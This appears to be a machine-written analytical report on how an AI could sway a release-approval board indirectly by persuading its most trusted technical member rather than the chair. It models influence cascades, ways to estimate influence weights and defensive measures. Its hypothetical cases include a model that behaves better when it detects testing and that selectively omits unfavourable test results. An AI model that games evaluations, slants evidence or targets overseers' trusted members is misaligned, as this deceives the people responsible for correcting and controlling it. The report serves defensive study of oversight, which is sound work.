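# AI persuasion aimed at the most trusted members of an oversight group

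## The worry, and the groups it concerns

Small groups of people now make some of the decisions about AI systems. A committee of a company's board can delay the release of a model, for instance, and a team of outside reviewers can report on whether the company's safety case is sound. An *oversight group* is any committee, board or panel that approves, rejects or advises on what an AI system or its developer may do. Such groups work mostly by reading and talking, and AI systems have become very good at both. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI did better than expert human persuaders, and it lists people who audit AI among those a misaligned system (one with aims its developers did not intend) might try to sway. The worry here is that such a system might target the member whose opinion the others wait for, rather than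 the more obvious target, the person who signs the decision.

A company has asked a hypothetical panel of five whether a new model may go on general release. The chair is a former regulator, and under the panel's rules her signature settles the decision. The other members are a lawyer, an economist, a hospital administrator and an engineer who has spent fifteen years finding faults in software. When a question turns technical, the other four look to him.

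In the weeks before the meeting, the engineer runs the model through trials and asks it to explain some odd results. At first he wants a delay, because the model behaved better whenever it seemed to detect that it was being tested. By the meeting he has changed his mind, and he tells the panel that the results have a harmless explanation. The economist and the administrator, who could not follow the test logs, drop their objections. The lawyer goes along, and the chair signs without ever having communicated with the model.

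The chair is the *formal decision-maker*, the person or office whose signature or vote decides the matter under the group's rules. The engineer is the *trusted member*, the member whose view most changes the views of the others, whatever their title. Researchers who study how opinions spread use an older term, *opinion leader*, for someone whose views others tend to adopt. A trusted member is the opinion leader of a small group. The *direct route* to the decision would be to persuade the chair, while the *indirect route* would be to persuade the trusted member, who then influences the others.

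On some boards one person holds both positions, so the two routes are the same. Trust can also shift with the subject. This panel might follow the lawyer and ignore the engineer on questions of liability.

### Three steps that must all succeed

The indirect route works only if an AI (or whoever is using it) finds the trusted member and convinces them, and their new view then influences the group's decision.

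An AI may not need to search for the most trusted member of a board, even though no organisation chart lists who trusts whom, because the board may give its most respected technical member the job of dealing with the system. The panel itself sent the engineer to question the model, because he was the one who could judge its answers. An AI that pressed the same case on everyone it met would therefore still have reached him.

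He ought to be harder to convince than the economist, because he knows the field and can run his own tests. But he also spends far more hours with the model than anyone else, and those hours may be *private contact*, meaning communication that the other members do not see between one member and an interested party, human or AI. If nobody else reads the transcripts, the rest of the panel knows only what he reports about them.

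*Carry-over* is the part of a change in one member's view that reaches the group's decision. It depends partly on *influence weight*, the share of a member's revised view that comes from a given colleague's view. Suppose the lawyer puts the chance of a serious fault at 40%, hears the engineer put it at 10%, and settles on 25%. She has moved halfway to his estimate, so his influence weight with her is one half.

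Carry-over can also come from a *persuasion cascade*, a sequence in which one member's approval leads others to approve without examining the case themselves. The economist approves because the engineer has, the administrator approves because two colleagues have, and the chair sees what look like four separate endorsements, although only the engineer studied the model. *Sealed judgments*, views that members record before discussion and before seeing one another's views, would at least have given the panel a record of what each member thought before the engineer spoke.

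Because every step has to succeed, the chances multiply. If, to use made-up numbers, the chance of finding the engineer is 0.5, the chance of convincing him once found is 0.3, and the chance that the panel then follows him is 0.6, the indirect route succeeds 9% of the time. If the panel sends him to the model, finding him is certain and the figure doubles to 18%.

Persuading the chair directly may also not be enough, because she may still have to sign over the engineer's objection. If the AI has the same 0.3 chance of convincing her, and she would overrule him one time in four, the direct route succeeds 7.5% of the time. If she overruled specialists four times in five, it would succeed 24% of the time, and the board should worry about her first. Which route is more likely to succeed therefore depends on how the particular group behaves, and a board can learn something about that. Because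 every step in a route has to succeed, a rule that reliably blocks any one step blocks the route.

### Persuasion, advice and coercion

The engineer's change of mind does not by itself count against him. A panel appoints a technical member to examine the evidence and follow it, including when it supports approval. If the odd results did have a harmless cause, and he found it and told his colleagues, then he did his job and the panel was right to listen.

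Honest advice, from a person or an AI, consists of evidence and reasoning that colleagues can check and that the member would still accept after seeing everything the adviser knows. The persuasion a board should fear aims at a verdict and selects whatever leads the listener to it, though every statement may be true. For example, an AI could answer the engineer's questions accurately for a month, dwelling on eleven tests that have innocent explanations and never mentioning a twelfth that doesn't.

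Intent is a poor test for telling good advice from slanted persuasion. A board will struggle to establish an AI's intent, and a system that merely tends to tell people what pleases them could mislead the engineer as badly as one with a plan. It is more practical to ask whether he would hold the same view after seeing the twelfth test, and whether his colleagues can trace his reasons back to material they can open themselves. Without that material, the other four cannot tell the difference, because in both cases a colleague they respect tells them that he was wrong before.

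Bribery and threats are outside the scope of this report. They change what a member stands to gain or lose, but can leave the member's beliefs unchanged. The member knows when this has happened, and boards already have rules on gifts, conflicts of interest and reporting that address it. A member who has only been persuaded has nothing to declare under those rules.

### Three oversight groups as they stand in late 2026

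OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the nearest real counterpart to the invented panel. It belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, OpenAI Group PBC. When the Foundation announced a new member in September 2026, it described the committee as governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The new member is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he is joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, while the Foundation says he is joining its board and will be a non-voting observer on the company's.

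It is not entirely clear who formally decides on a release. In 2024, OpenAI gave the committee, "along with the full board", authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been dealt with. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the committee could "request delays of model releases", which suggests a weaker power. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reads the 2025 restructuring agreements as letting the nonprofit, through the committee, require safeguards, including a halt. If the committee can only request a delay, it is an adviser and someone else makes the formal decision.

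Under the 2024 terms, company leadership briefs the members on safety evaluations for major releases, so at least part of what they know about a model comes from the company. The Foundation's announcement contains no voting rule and no information on whether members use AI tools to review the material they receive. The committee's deliberations are confidential, which Kolter cited in 2025 when he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. According to Not For Private Gain, he later testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had delayed some releases. Christiano, as a government adviser, will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations, according to the Foundation's announcement. Recusal is meant to address divided interests and doesn't cover a member who has been persuaded.

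Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is less directly involved in any single release. Anthropic describes it as an independent body of five trustees, and its formal power is over board membership. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of the company's stock-market listing, the Trust generally elects and removes the directors who form a majority of the board. The Trust's shares carry no vote on other stockholder matters, on which a single share held by the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

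Apart from choosing directors, the trustees' role is advisory. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined them in July 2026, Anthropic wrote that trustees advise the board and the company's leadership on critical decisions, particularly those involving AI's risks and effects on society. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) also describes a right to advance notice of certain key actions by the board. To affect these decisions, a persuaded trustee would therefore have to persuade the other trustees, and the Trust would then have to persuade directors or managers. Some of the effect would probably be lost at each stage. When choosing directors, however, the trustees are the formal decision-makers, and their choice will shape many later releases.

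Vacancies give each remaining member a larger share of the vote. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, counted four trustees and one vacancy in October, so each trustee was a quarter of the sitting body. Anthropic had announced earlier in the year that directors appointed by the Trust made up a majority of its board. But according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-seat board was vacant by 7 October. Its appointees then held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. Neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which might limit whom the trustees can appoint, was public at that date, though loops thought the listing might lead to their release.

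Only part of the trustees' contact with AI is publicly known. One trustee says in Kahn's report that he uses AI tools in his research every day. More importantly, the papers that overseers of Anthropic have to read now include judgments written by AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its August account of the dangers its models pose, has a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude is Anthropic's own model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the review shares one of his own doubts, that a developer who knows what its tests will measure may end up managing the measurement. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude also read and assessed an incident that Anthropic had redacted. Outsiders therefore get an AI's opinion of the incident instead of the evidence. The Trust can request an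 external review of these risk reports but, by both accounts, had not done so.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, decides what its own reviews conclude, but it only advises developers, who decide how to respond. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition, said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

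METR reviewers' access to Anthropic's AI systems and internal material changed during the autumn. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic announced a closer arrangement on 15 October. Six METR staff would get company hardware, a workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

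Better access lets reviewers check more, but it also leaves them knowing far more than the people who rely on them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of this on METR's word. They can learn from the redaction statements what kind of thing Anthropic removed, but not how the reviewers settled disagreements or whose reading of the ambiguous evidence prevailed.

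Published risk assessments do not appear to cover the indirect route. Mowshowitz lists the August report's eight pathways to catastrophe, and none explicitly includes the company's own directors, trustees or outside reviewers. The closest is an AI undermining decisions within major governments, though some cases might count as undermining safety research. METR's report on the four developers apparently also excluded the wider subject of indirect undermining of human control, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a machine-made summary and so a weak source.

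## Finding out who carries weight on a board

A board that wants to know how exposed it is to the indirect route must therefore study its own members to learn whose views they follow, and on which subjects.

### Asking, comparing and counting

The easiest method is a ten-minute questionnaire in which each member names the colleagues they consulted on the last few decisions and notes what they asked about. However, this records contact rather than influence. The hospital administrator may ring the economist every week because they get on well, and still vote as the engineer does. People also misremember their contacts. *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which staff of a university department or research centre overestimated how many friends they had there and underestimated how many collaborators.

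A more direct approach is to ask each member how far a colleague's contrary view would move them. The lawyer imagines hearing a much lower estimate of the risk from the engineer, writes down how far she would revise her own, and does the same for the other three colleagues. The answers measure influence weight itself and take perhaps twenty minutes per subject to collect, but they are guesses about an imaginary case. People who sit on a board to exercise independent judgment may also be reluctant to write down that they would adopt someone else's.

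*Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (2022) describes an experiment in which participants handed out chips to show who had influenced them, and could keep chips if the group had not convinced them. A board could also ask its members this way, right after a meeting, while they still remember what changed their minds.

Boards can also measure how members' views change without asking anyone to explain the change. Members record a sealed judgment before the meeting and a private one afterwards. Comparing the two can show changes that a member would deny or hasn't noticed, but the board has to keep doing this for a long time. If the lawyer's final view is a weighted average of the five starting views, with weights that add up to 1, there are four unknown weights and each meeting gives one equation. The board would need at least four meetings to work out the weights, and could do so only if the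 members' starting views differed enough and her weights never changed.

The weight members give one another's views changes over time. In *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (2016), Friedkin, Jia and Bullo had 30 small groups discuss 15 issues in a row. Their results fit a theory in which members are less open to others on the next issue after swaying a decision, and more open after failing to. *Scale-free interpersonal influences on opinions in complex systems* (2014) treats the weights as specific to an issue, so records from a year of mixed business would combine several patterns. Before-and-after records are therefore more useful for checking a questionnaire than for replacing it. If the lawyer writes that the engineer hardly affects her, but she ends six of seven meetings closer to his starting view, someone should ask her about it.

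Counting speaking time takes almost no effort once a board records its meetings. *ML-SPEAK* (2024) cites research showing that speaking often is one of the most consistent predictors of who emerges as a leader. But it also cites a finding that in mixed-sex pairs men talk more than women even when the woman is more dominant, so a count may overrate some members. It will also miss people who say little. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) points to research on influential listeners, who take in views from several sources and may shape the group's opinion that way. Lehmann-Willenbrock, Voelpel and Van Vugt looked beyond speaking time. They filmed 42 self-managed teams at their first, midterm and final meetings, analysed what members said, and compared it with the leadership ratings that all members gave one another.

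### The reflection problem

Suppose the engineer and the economist both oppose release at the start of the month and support it by the end. One may have followed the other, or both may have read the same reassuring test report. Their votes look the same either way. *Leaders in Social Movements* (Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a version of the reflection problem, which it traces to a 1993 paper by Manski. The problem is that it is hard to tell a person who influences a group from one who moves along with it.

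The risk from the indirect route depends on why the economist agrees with the engineer. An AI that misleads him also gets her vote if she follows his lead, but not if she reads the reports herself. A board that inferred influence from agreement alone would give him the same weight in both cases.

Researchers get around the problem by assigning people to groups at random. Boudreau and colleagues randomly chose which workers' discussion groups would include union leaders. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, repeatedly assigned leaders to new groups at random and measured how each group performed. If a leader's groups keep doing well whoever else is in them, the leader is probably the reason.

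A board with five fixed members can't reshuffle them, but it can collect sealed judgments after everyone has read the papers and before anyone discusses them. Those judgments already include any shared reaction to the papers, so any later change must come from the discussion or from facts that emerge during it. This method doesn't identify which speaker caused the change, and it misses earlier influence, such as a phone call the night before.

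Choosing the first speaker at random would help a little more, because the board could see whether members end up closer to the engineer's position when he speaks first. But a panel that meets monthly holds 24 meetings in two years, and he would speak first at about five of them, so the board could detect only a very large effect.

### Do colleagues know who is influential?

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether people can name the influential members of their community. In 213 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, they told a few households about a raffle that anyone could enter with a free phone call. In a third of the villages they told randomly chosen households, in another third they told village elders, and in the rest they told people whom other villagers had named as good at spreading information. The average number of calls was 8.1 with random households, 6.9 with elders and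 11.7 with nominees. Elders did no better than random households, even though they had authority and were respected.

A second trial, in 521 villages in Haryana, used news about immunisation camps. An average of 18 children received a vaccine at each monthly camp in villages where the researchers had informed random households, and 23 where they had informed nominees. In some villages the researchers instead asked people whom they trusted. Informing those nominees led to results in between, which the researchers could not reliably distinguish from either of the other two groups' results.

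This makes the trials harder to apply to a board, where trust matters. Passing on news of a raffle doesn't require anyone to change their mind, and the model of gossip in an earlier version of the paper, *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2014), leaves out trust and endorsement. The trials are good evidence that nominations beat status at finding people who spread information, but weaker evidence that nominations find people whose judgment others adopt.

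In 33 villages where Banerjee and colleagues had already mapped the social network, the people villagers nominated tended to be well placed to spread information, even after allowing for leadership status and number of contacts. People in such villages often don't know who is linked to whom, but the researchers suggest that villagers only have to notice whose name they hear often. The 2014 version of the paper found some overlap between nominees and formal leaders, so rank is still a clue.

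There is less evidence from organisations. In the Myanmar garment factories that Boudreau and colleagues studied, workers went to unelected line leaders for advice more often than to their elected union presidents. Most line leaders got the role because union members recommended them. But the sample contained 170 line leaders and 18 presidents, so line leaders may simply have been easier to find.

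No study appears to have compared nominations with rank on an oversight board. Board members have an advantage over villagers because they sit in the same room and can watch one another react. If a board asks its members only one question, it should probably be whose change of mind on a technical matter would most change everyone else's. If four of the five members name the same person, that answer deserves more confidence than rank on the organisation chart.

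### Could an AI work it out from the minutes?

The test closest to a board meeting comes from Wu, Goldwasser and colleagues' *Identifying Power Relations in Conversations using Multi-Agent Social Reasoning* (2025). They took 151 short exchanges between a professor and a student from recorded research meetings and asked which speaker had more power, counting the professor as the correct answer every time. GPT-3.5 was right 49.0% of the time and human judges 46.3%, both slightly worse than a coin toss. A small model trained on similar exchanges reached 55.0%. However, GPT-3.5 is very old, and each exchange had only six turns.

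Newer models have also done poorly. In *Who Are They to Each Other?*, Guan, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models transcripts of natural conversations and asked whether the speakers were strangers and, if not, what their relationship was. GPT-5 mini was right 67.7% of the time on the first question, and it identified the exact relationship for 42.6% of the pairs who knew each other. Always giving the most common answer would have scored higher on both questions, because 72.7% of all pairs knew each other and 62% of those were friends. GPT-5.4 did no better, and at its highest reasoning setting it identified only 25.5% of the exact relationships. People also did poorly, scoring 70.6% on the first question and 29.6% on the second for a sample of 50 transcripts.

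Who holds power is closer to what a board would want to hide than who knows whom. In *The Shape of Power*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) asked people and models who held more power in scenes from French and Egyptian Arabic films. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the human judges agreed with each other at 0.57 for the French scenes and 0.44 for the Arabic ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 agreed with the humans at between 0.12 and 0.34. The models recognised institutional authority more reliably than personal influence. If that holds for boards, an AI reading a transcript would identify the chair more easily than an engineer whose influence is personal.

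Models have done better with written messages. *Who Plays Which Role When?* (Song, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used 6,307 workplace-chat messages from 55 students on 18 project teams to predict how teammates would rate each student's work. Given one student rated above the team average and one rated below it, GPT-5.1 put them in the right order about 70% of the time. That rose to 73% when the researchers had GPT-5.1 label each student's role, such as initiator or facilitator, and trained a simple statistical model on the labels. *Power Networks* (Lam, Xu and Prabhakaran), an older study of email threads, inferred with 80.4% accuracy which of two people held more power. But people whose work is rated highly or who hold more power aren't necessarily the ones whose opinions others adopt.

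*Expertise and confidence explain how social influence evolves along intellective tasks* (2020) comes closest to the full task. Its model estimated a group's whole pattern of influence from the text and timing of messages and each member's performance. However, the researchers had members' periodic ratings of one another, which an outsider usually wouldn't have.

Transcripts may also omit the most useful information. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), AI agents that had changed their position rarely said so in their messages, and the researchers found the changes only by questioning them separately. If board members adopted a colleague's view without saying so, an AI reading the transcripts would have just as little evidence of the change.

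No published study seems to have tested this on a real board. The results suggest that an AI would learn little about influence from a few pages of minutes. But nobody has tested what one of the stronger models of late 2026 could learn from a year of a board's emails, so a board should not assume it would fail.

### From answers to a table of weights

Suppose each member of the invented panel divides 100 points according to how much their final view on a technical question would depend on their own judgment and on each colleague's. The lawyer gives 40 points to herself, 40 to the engineer, 10 to the chair, and 5 each to the economist and the administrator. Dividing her points by 100 gives one row of a table of influence weights. The table follows Friedkin and colleagues' layout, in which each row adds up to 1 and the diagonal shows the weight each member gives their own view.

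| Whose view is changing | Chair | Lawyer | Economist | Administrator | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Lawyer | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Economist | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Administrator | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Engineer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Each column shows how much the others rely on one person. The engineer's four colleagues give him an average weight of 0.43. The chair and the economist come next, at 0.09 each. *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018) notes that influence need not be equal in both directions. Here, the lawyer gives the engineer eight times the weight he gives her.

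The question about contrary views can be used to check the weights. When the lawyer had heard only the engineer's estimate, she moved halfway towards it, which is consistent with a row that gives him the same weight as herself. If she had moved only a tenth of the way, one of her two answers would have to be wrong. The panel would need a separate table for questions of liability.

Anyone who reads the finished table learns which member to try to persuade. Song and colleagues warn that people could misuse even their role labels for surveillance or high-stakes evaluation, and a table of influence weights is more revealing. Within the board, a chair could also use the table to line up votes, and the administrator, whose colleagues give him almost no weight, might stop speaking up.

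The board should probably appoint an outside facilitator, whom the company under review does not employ or pay, to hold the results. The facilitator should collect the answers on paper, destroy them once the table is complete, and keep the table off any system that the company's AI tools can search, including meeting assistants and shared drives. The full board needs to know only how concentrated its influence is and on which subjects. The engineer should hear privately that he is the trusted member, because he most needs to keep a record of his conversations with the model.

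## Working out how far one persuaded member moves the decision

The weights in the table describe a single exchange of views, but a panel may discuss a release several times, and the engineer's opinion can reach the chair through the lawyer and the economist as well as directly. We need a model of how views change to work out his total influence on her, and the answer depends a good deal on the model.

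### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the simplest such model in 1974. In each round of discussion, every member's new view is a weighted average of all members' views from the previous round, including their own. Jackson and Golub (2020), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, write the rule as p(t) = T p(t−1), where p is the list of views and T is the table of weights.

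Members who average in this way count some information twice. When the economist repeats what she heard from the engineer, the chair treats it as a new opinion. People seem to make this kind of mistake. *Networks* (2016) cites evidence that people are far from rational in handling what others tell them, even in very small, simple networks. It also cites field experiments whose results are compatible with naive averaging.

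For easier arithmetic, suppose that each of the engineer's four colleagues gives his view a weight of 0.3 and their own a weight of 0.7. He gives his own view 0.9 and the average of theirs 0.1, or 0.025 each. If they talk for long enough, all five settle on the same view, a weighted average of their starting views. A member's share in that average is the sum of the weights that everyone gives them, each multiplied by the giver's share. If the engineer's share is s, then s = 0.9s + 0.3(1 − s), so s = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. Each of the others has a share of 0.0625, so the engineer's starting view counts twelve times as much as the chair's.

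His share depends equally on how much he listens to his colleagues and how much they listen to him. If he gave them a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.1, his share would fall to one half. It also depends on who listens to him, because people are influential in this model when influential people listen to them, as *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) explains.

Such a lopsided panel is less accurate even if nobody is trying to mislead it. Jackson and Golub prove that the views in a growing group converge on the truth only if the share of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. A similar calculation applies to a panel of five. If the members' starting errors are independent and of similar size, the panel's settled view is about as accurate as the average of 1.7 people's views, compared with five people's views if the shares were equal.

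Suppose an AI shifts one member's estimate of the risk by 20 points before the discussion and does not influence the panel again. The effect on the chair is the same whatever views the members started with, so we can trace it separately from those views.

| Change in the chair's view | AI persuades the engineer (indirect route) | AI persuades the chair (direct route) |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0 | 20 |
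| After round 1 | 6 | 14 |
| After round 2 | 9.6 | 9.95 |
| After round 3 | 11.8 | 7.2 |
| In the long run | 15 | 1.25 |

The indirect route moves the chair further than the direct route only from the third round onward. On the indirect route, she takes 0.3 of the engineer's 20 points in the first round, so she moves 6 points. In the same round, the engineer drifts back to 18 because he gives his unpersuaded colleagues a little weight. In the second round, she keeps 0.7 of her 6 points and adds 0.3 of his 18, which brings her to 9.6. On the direct route, she starts with the full 20 points, and her colleagues pull her back a little further each round.

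The chair either signs or refuses, so these differences matter only when her estimate is near the point where she would change her answer. Suppose all five members initially put the risk of a serious fault at 30%, and the chair signs if her estimate is below 20%. If the AI has persuaded the engineer, the chair refuses after two rounds and signs after three. If it has persuaded the chair instead, she signs after one round but refuses after two, because her estimate is back at 20.05%.

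The comparison also assumes that the AI can move either person by the same amount. After three rounds, 59% of a shift in the engineer's view has reached the chair, whereas she would have kept 36% of a shift in her own. The indirect route therefore moves her further if the AI can move him more than 0.61 times as far as it could move her. After one round, it would have to move him more than 2.3 times as far. If the AI can keep talking to the chair between rounds and undo her colleagues' influence, the direct route always moves her further.

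With the fuller table of weights from the panel's questionnaire, the indirect route overtakes the direct one sooner, by the second round. If the AI has persuaded the engineer, the chair moves 7 points after one round and 10.6 after two, compared with 8 and 4 if it has persuaded the chair directly. A spreadsheet is enough for this calculation.

It is harder to say what counts as a round. *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect* (2019) studies averaging that stops after a limited number of rounds, which is closer to a real meeting than averaging that continues indefinitely. A panel that votes after one presentation has perhaps had one round, while a panel that exchanges emails for a month and meets twice may have had five or six.

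### Members who hold on to their first view

In DeGroot's model, members gradually forget where they started. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen changed the rule so that members stay attached to their first view. A chair who gives her own view a weight of 0.7 takes 70% of each new view from her view before the discussion and 30% from the weighted average of members' current views.

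This small change reverses the result. With the same weights, persuading the engineer moves the chair by 1.8 points in the first round and never by more than about 2.3. If the AI instead persuades the chair before the discussion, she ends up 17.7 points from where she would have been. The results for the fuller table are closer, at 7.1 points by the indirect route and 10.8 by the direct one.

The changed rule also has better evidence behind it. Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Mathematical Structures in Group Decision-Making on Resource Allocation Distributions*, asked groups of three or four students to agree on how to divide up a diet, new teaching posts or a state budget, among other things. The students recorded their views privately before and after talking, then handed out 100 chips to show who had affected their final answer. The researchers put the chips and the first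 views into the formula without adjusting it to fit the results. The
predicted changes in view had correlations of 0.77 to 0.85 with the actual changes. The correlation was 0.81 in the earlier 15-issue experiment by Friedkin and colleagues.

These correlations are strong, but the students gave out the chips after the discussion. The results therefore show that averaging describes what happened in a group once its members have said who moved them. A board would need the weights beforehand, and its members may not know them. The 2019 paper gives as its two main limitations that the weights were self-reported and that nobody had run these experiments on working groups outside the laboratory.

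Under this rule, which route is more dangerous depends on how independent the chair is. If all four colleagues put the same weight on themselves and give the rest to the engineer, the two routes move the chair equally far when that self-weight is about 0.38. Below that, the indirect route moves her further. In the 15-issue experiment the average self-weight was about 0.64, which would favour the direct route. But those students were discussing everyday dilemmas on which anyone can have an opinion. A chair who can't read a test log might well give herself less than 0.38 when judging what the log means.

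If the panel instead decides by majority vote, persuading the chair directly gains little more than her own vote, because her colleagues' views barely change under either rule. Persuading the engineer moves all four colleagues from the first round, though only slightly under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule.

### Trust that doesn't stay fixed

Both versions of averaging keep the weights fixed while the members talk. In practice, the lawyer might wonder why a man who wanted a delay three weeks ago now wants to go ahead. If his reversal made all four colleagues halve the weight they give him, from 0.3 to 0.15, his long-run share in DeGroot's model would fall from 0.75 to 0.6. A good explanation could instead raise his share, since people may be impressed when someone changes his mind about evidence he knows well.

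The weights can change a lot over a long series of decisions. The theory that Friedkin and colleagues tested in 2016 predicts that one member usually stops being influenced by the others and gains nearly all the influence, while everyone else's falls towards zero. In the experiment, members gained influence at different rates, and over time members were more often completely unmoved by the others. A board that measured its weights in its first year may therefore underestimate how much it now depends on one person.

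Averaging also leaves out evidence that arrives during the discussion. *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect* cites a model by Jadbabaie and colleagues in which a constant flow of new information, together with basic connections between people, is enough to overcome any one individual's influence. A misled engineer would then have less influence on a panel whose other members keep getting their own test results, but on many panels the engineer is the one who brings the results.

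### A group that can read the file

Members of a review board can also read the file themselves, and averaging doesn't predict when they will. *Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) centres on that choice. A sponsor wants a group to approve a project. Each member will either gain G from it or lose L, and doesn't know which. A member can find out by examining the sponsor's report, which takes effort worth c. Under the unanimity rule, any member can block the project.

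The gain and the loss need not be money. For the hospital administrator the loss might be harm to patients, and for the lawyer a lawsuit. Members' interests can therefore differ, and one member may learn very little from what is good news for another.

Consider one member who thinks she will gain with probability p. There are three comparisons for her to make:

- Approving without reading gives her pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is better than refusing if p is at least L/(G + L).
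- Reading and then approving only if she would gain gives her pG − c. This is better than refusing outright if p is at least c/G.
- Reading saves her from an expected loss of (1 − p)L but costs c. She will not bother if p is above 1 − c/L.

Let G and L both be 1 and let c be 0.1. She then refuses without opening the file if p is below 0.1, and approves without opening it if p is above 0.9. In between, she reads the file if the sponsor gives it to her. If the sponsor doesn't, she approves only if p is at least 0.5.

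Suppose a release needs the approval of both the engineer, whose p is 0.4, and the chair, whose p is 0.3. Neither will approve without some good news. The degree to which their interests are nested is ρ (rho). With probability ρ, the engineer gains whenever the chair does, and with probability 1 − ρ their gains are independent. The chance that both gain is 0.3 × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × 0.4], or 0.12 + 0.18ρ.

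The sponsor wants as few people as possible to read the file, because each reader might refuse. If ρ is 0, neither member learns anything from the other's approval, so both have to read the file, and the chance of approval is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

As ρ rises, each person's approval becomes stronger evidence that the other will gain. Once the chair has read the file and approved, the engineer's chance of gaining rises to 0.4 + 0.6ρ. This reaches 0.5 when ρ is 1/6, and from there he will approve because she did. Only she has to read the file, so the chance of approval jumps to 0.3. Similarly, the engineer's approval raises the chair's chance of gaining to 0.3 + 0.45ρ, which reaches 0.5 when ρ is 4/9. From there the sponsor can give the file to the engineer alone, and the chance of approval is 0.4.

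This is a persuasion cascade, and the chair is sensible to follow the engineer. She has good reason to think that what suits him will probably suit her, and following him saves her the effort of reading the file. But when ρ is exactly 4/9, she loses from half of the releases she signs. If both had read the file, the chance of approval would have been 0.2 and neither would ever have lost from a release.

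The same reasoning works for larger groups. *Consensus building* calls the sponsor's best target the "informational pivot". In a group with fully nested interests that needs unanimity, this is the most favourable member who would still read the file and whose approval would convince the most reluctant member. If five members have chances of gaining of 0.95, 0.6, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25, and the last will follow only someone whose own chance was no higher than 0.5, the pivot is the member at 0.45. A board that watched only its keenest member, or only the one most likely to block, would miss the pivot. The paper notes that a lobbying organisation's website similarly distinguishes a "decision-influencer" from a "decision-maker".

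### Enthusiasts, extra signatures and unread files

If the engineer's chance of gaining were 0.95 and everyone knew it, he would be no use to the sponsor. Reading the file would lower his payoff by 0.1 and spare him an expected loss of only 0.05, so he would approve without reading. The chair would learn nothing from his approval, so she would have to read the file herself, and the chance of approval would be 0.3, the same as if she were deciding alone.

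Even a moderate increase in his enthusiasm can hurt the sponsor. With ρ at 4/9, raising his chance from 0.4 to 0.5 makes his approval less informative, so the chair stops following him and the chance of approval falls from 0.4 to 0.3. An AI that wants a release approved therefore gains more from convincing a known sceptic, such as an engineer who has been asking for a delay, than from convincing someone who was always in favour.

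In DeGroot's model the answer is the opposite, because an enthusiast with a large weight pulls everyone towards him whatever his reasons. Which model is more accurate depends on whether his colleagues know how he leans and allow for it. If he has kept his enthusiasm to himself, they may follow him because they believe he has read the file carefully.

Requiring an extra signature can also make a release more likely. Suppose the chair decides alone and her chance of gaining is 0.08. That is below 0.1, so she refuses without reading and the release never goes through. Now add a second person who can also block it. His chance of gaining is 0.15, and he gains whenever she does. He is just willing to read. If he approves, her chance rises to 0.08/0.15, or about 0.53, and she signs. The release now goes through 15% of the time.

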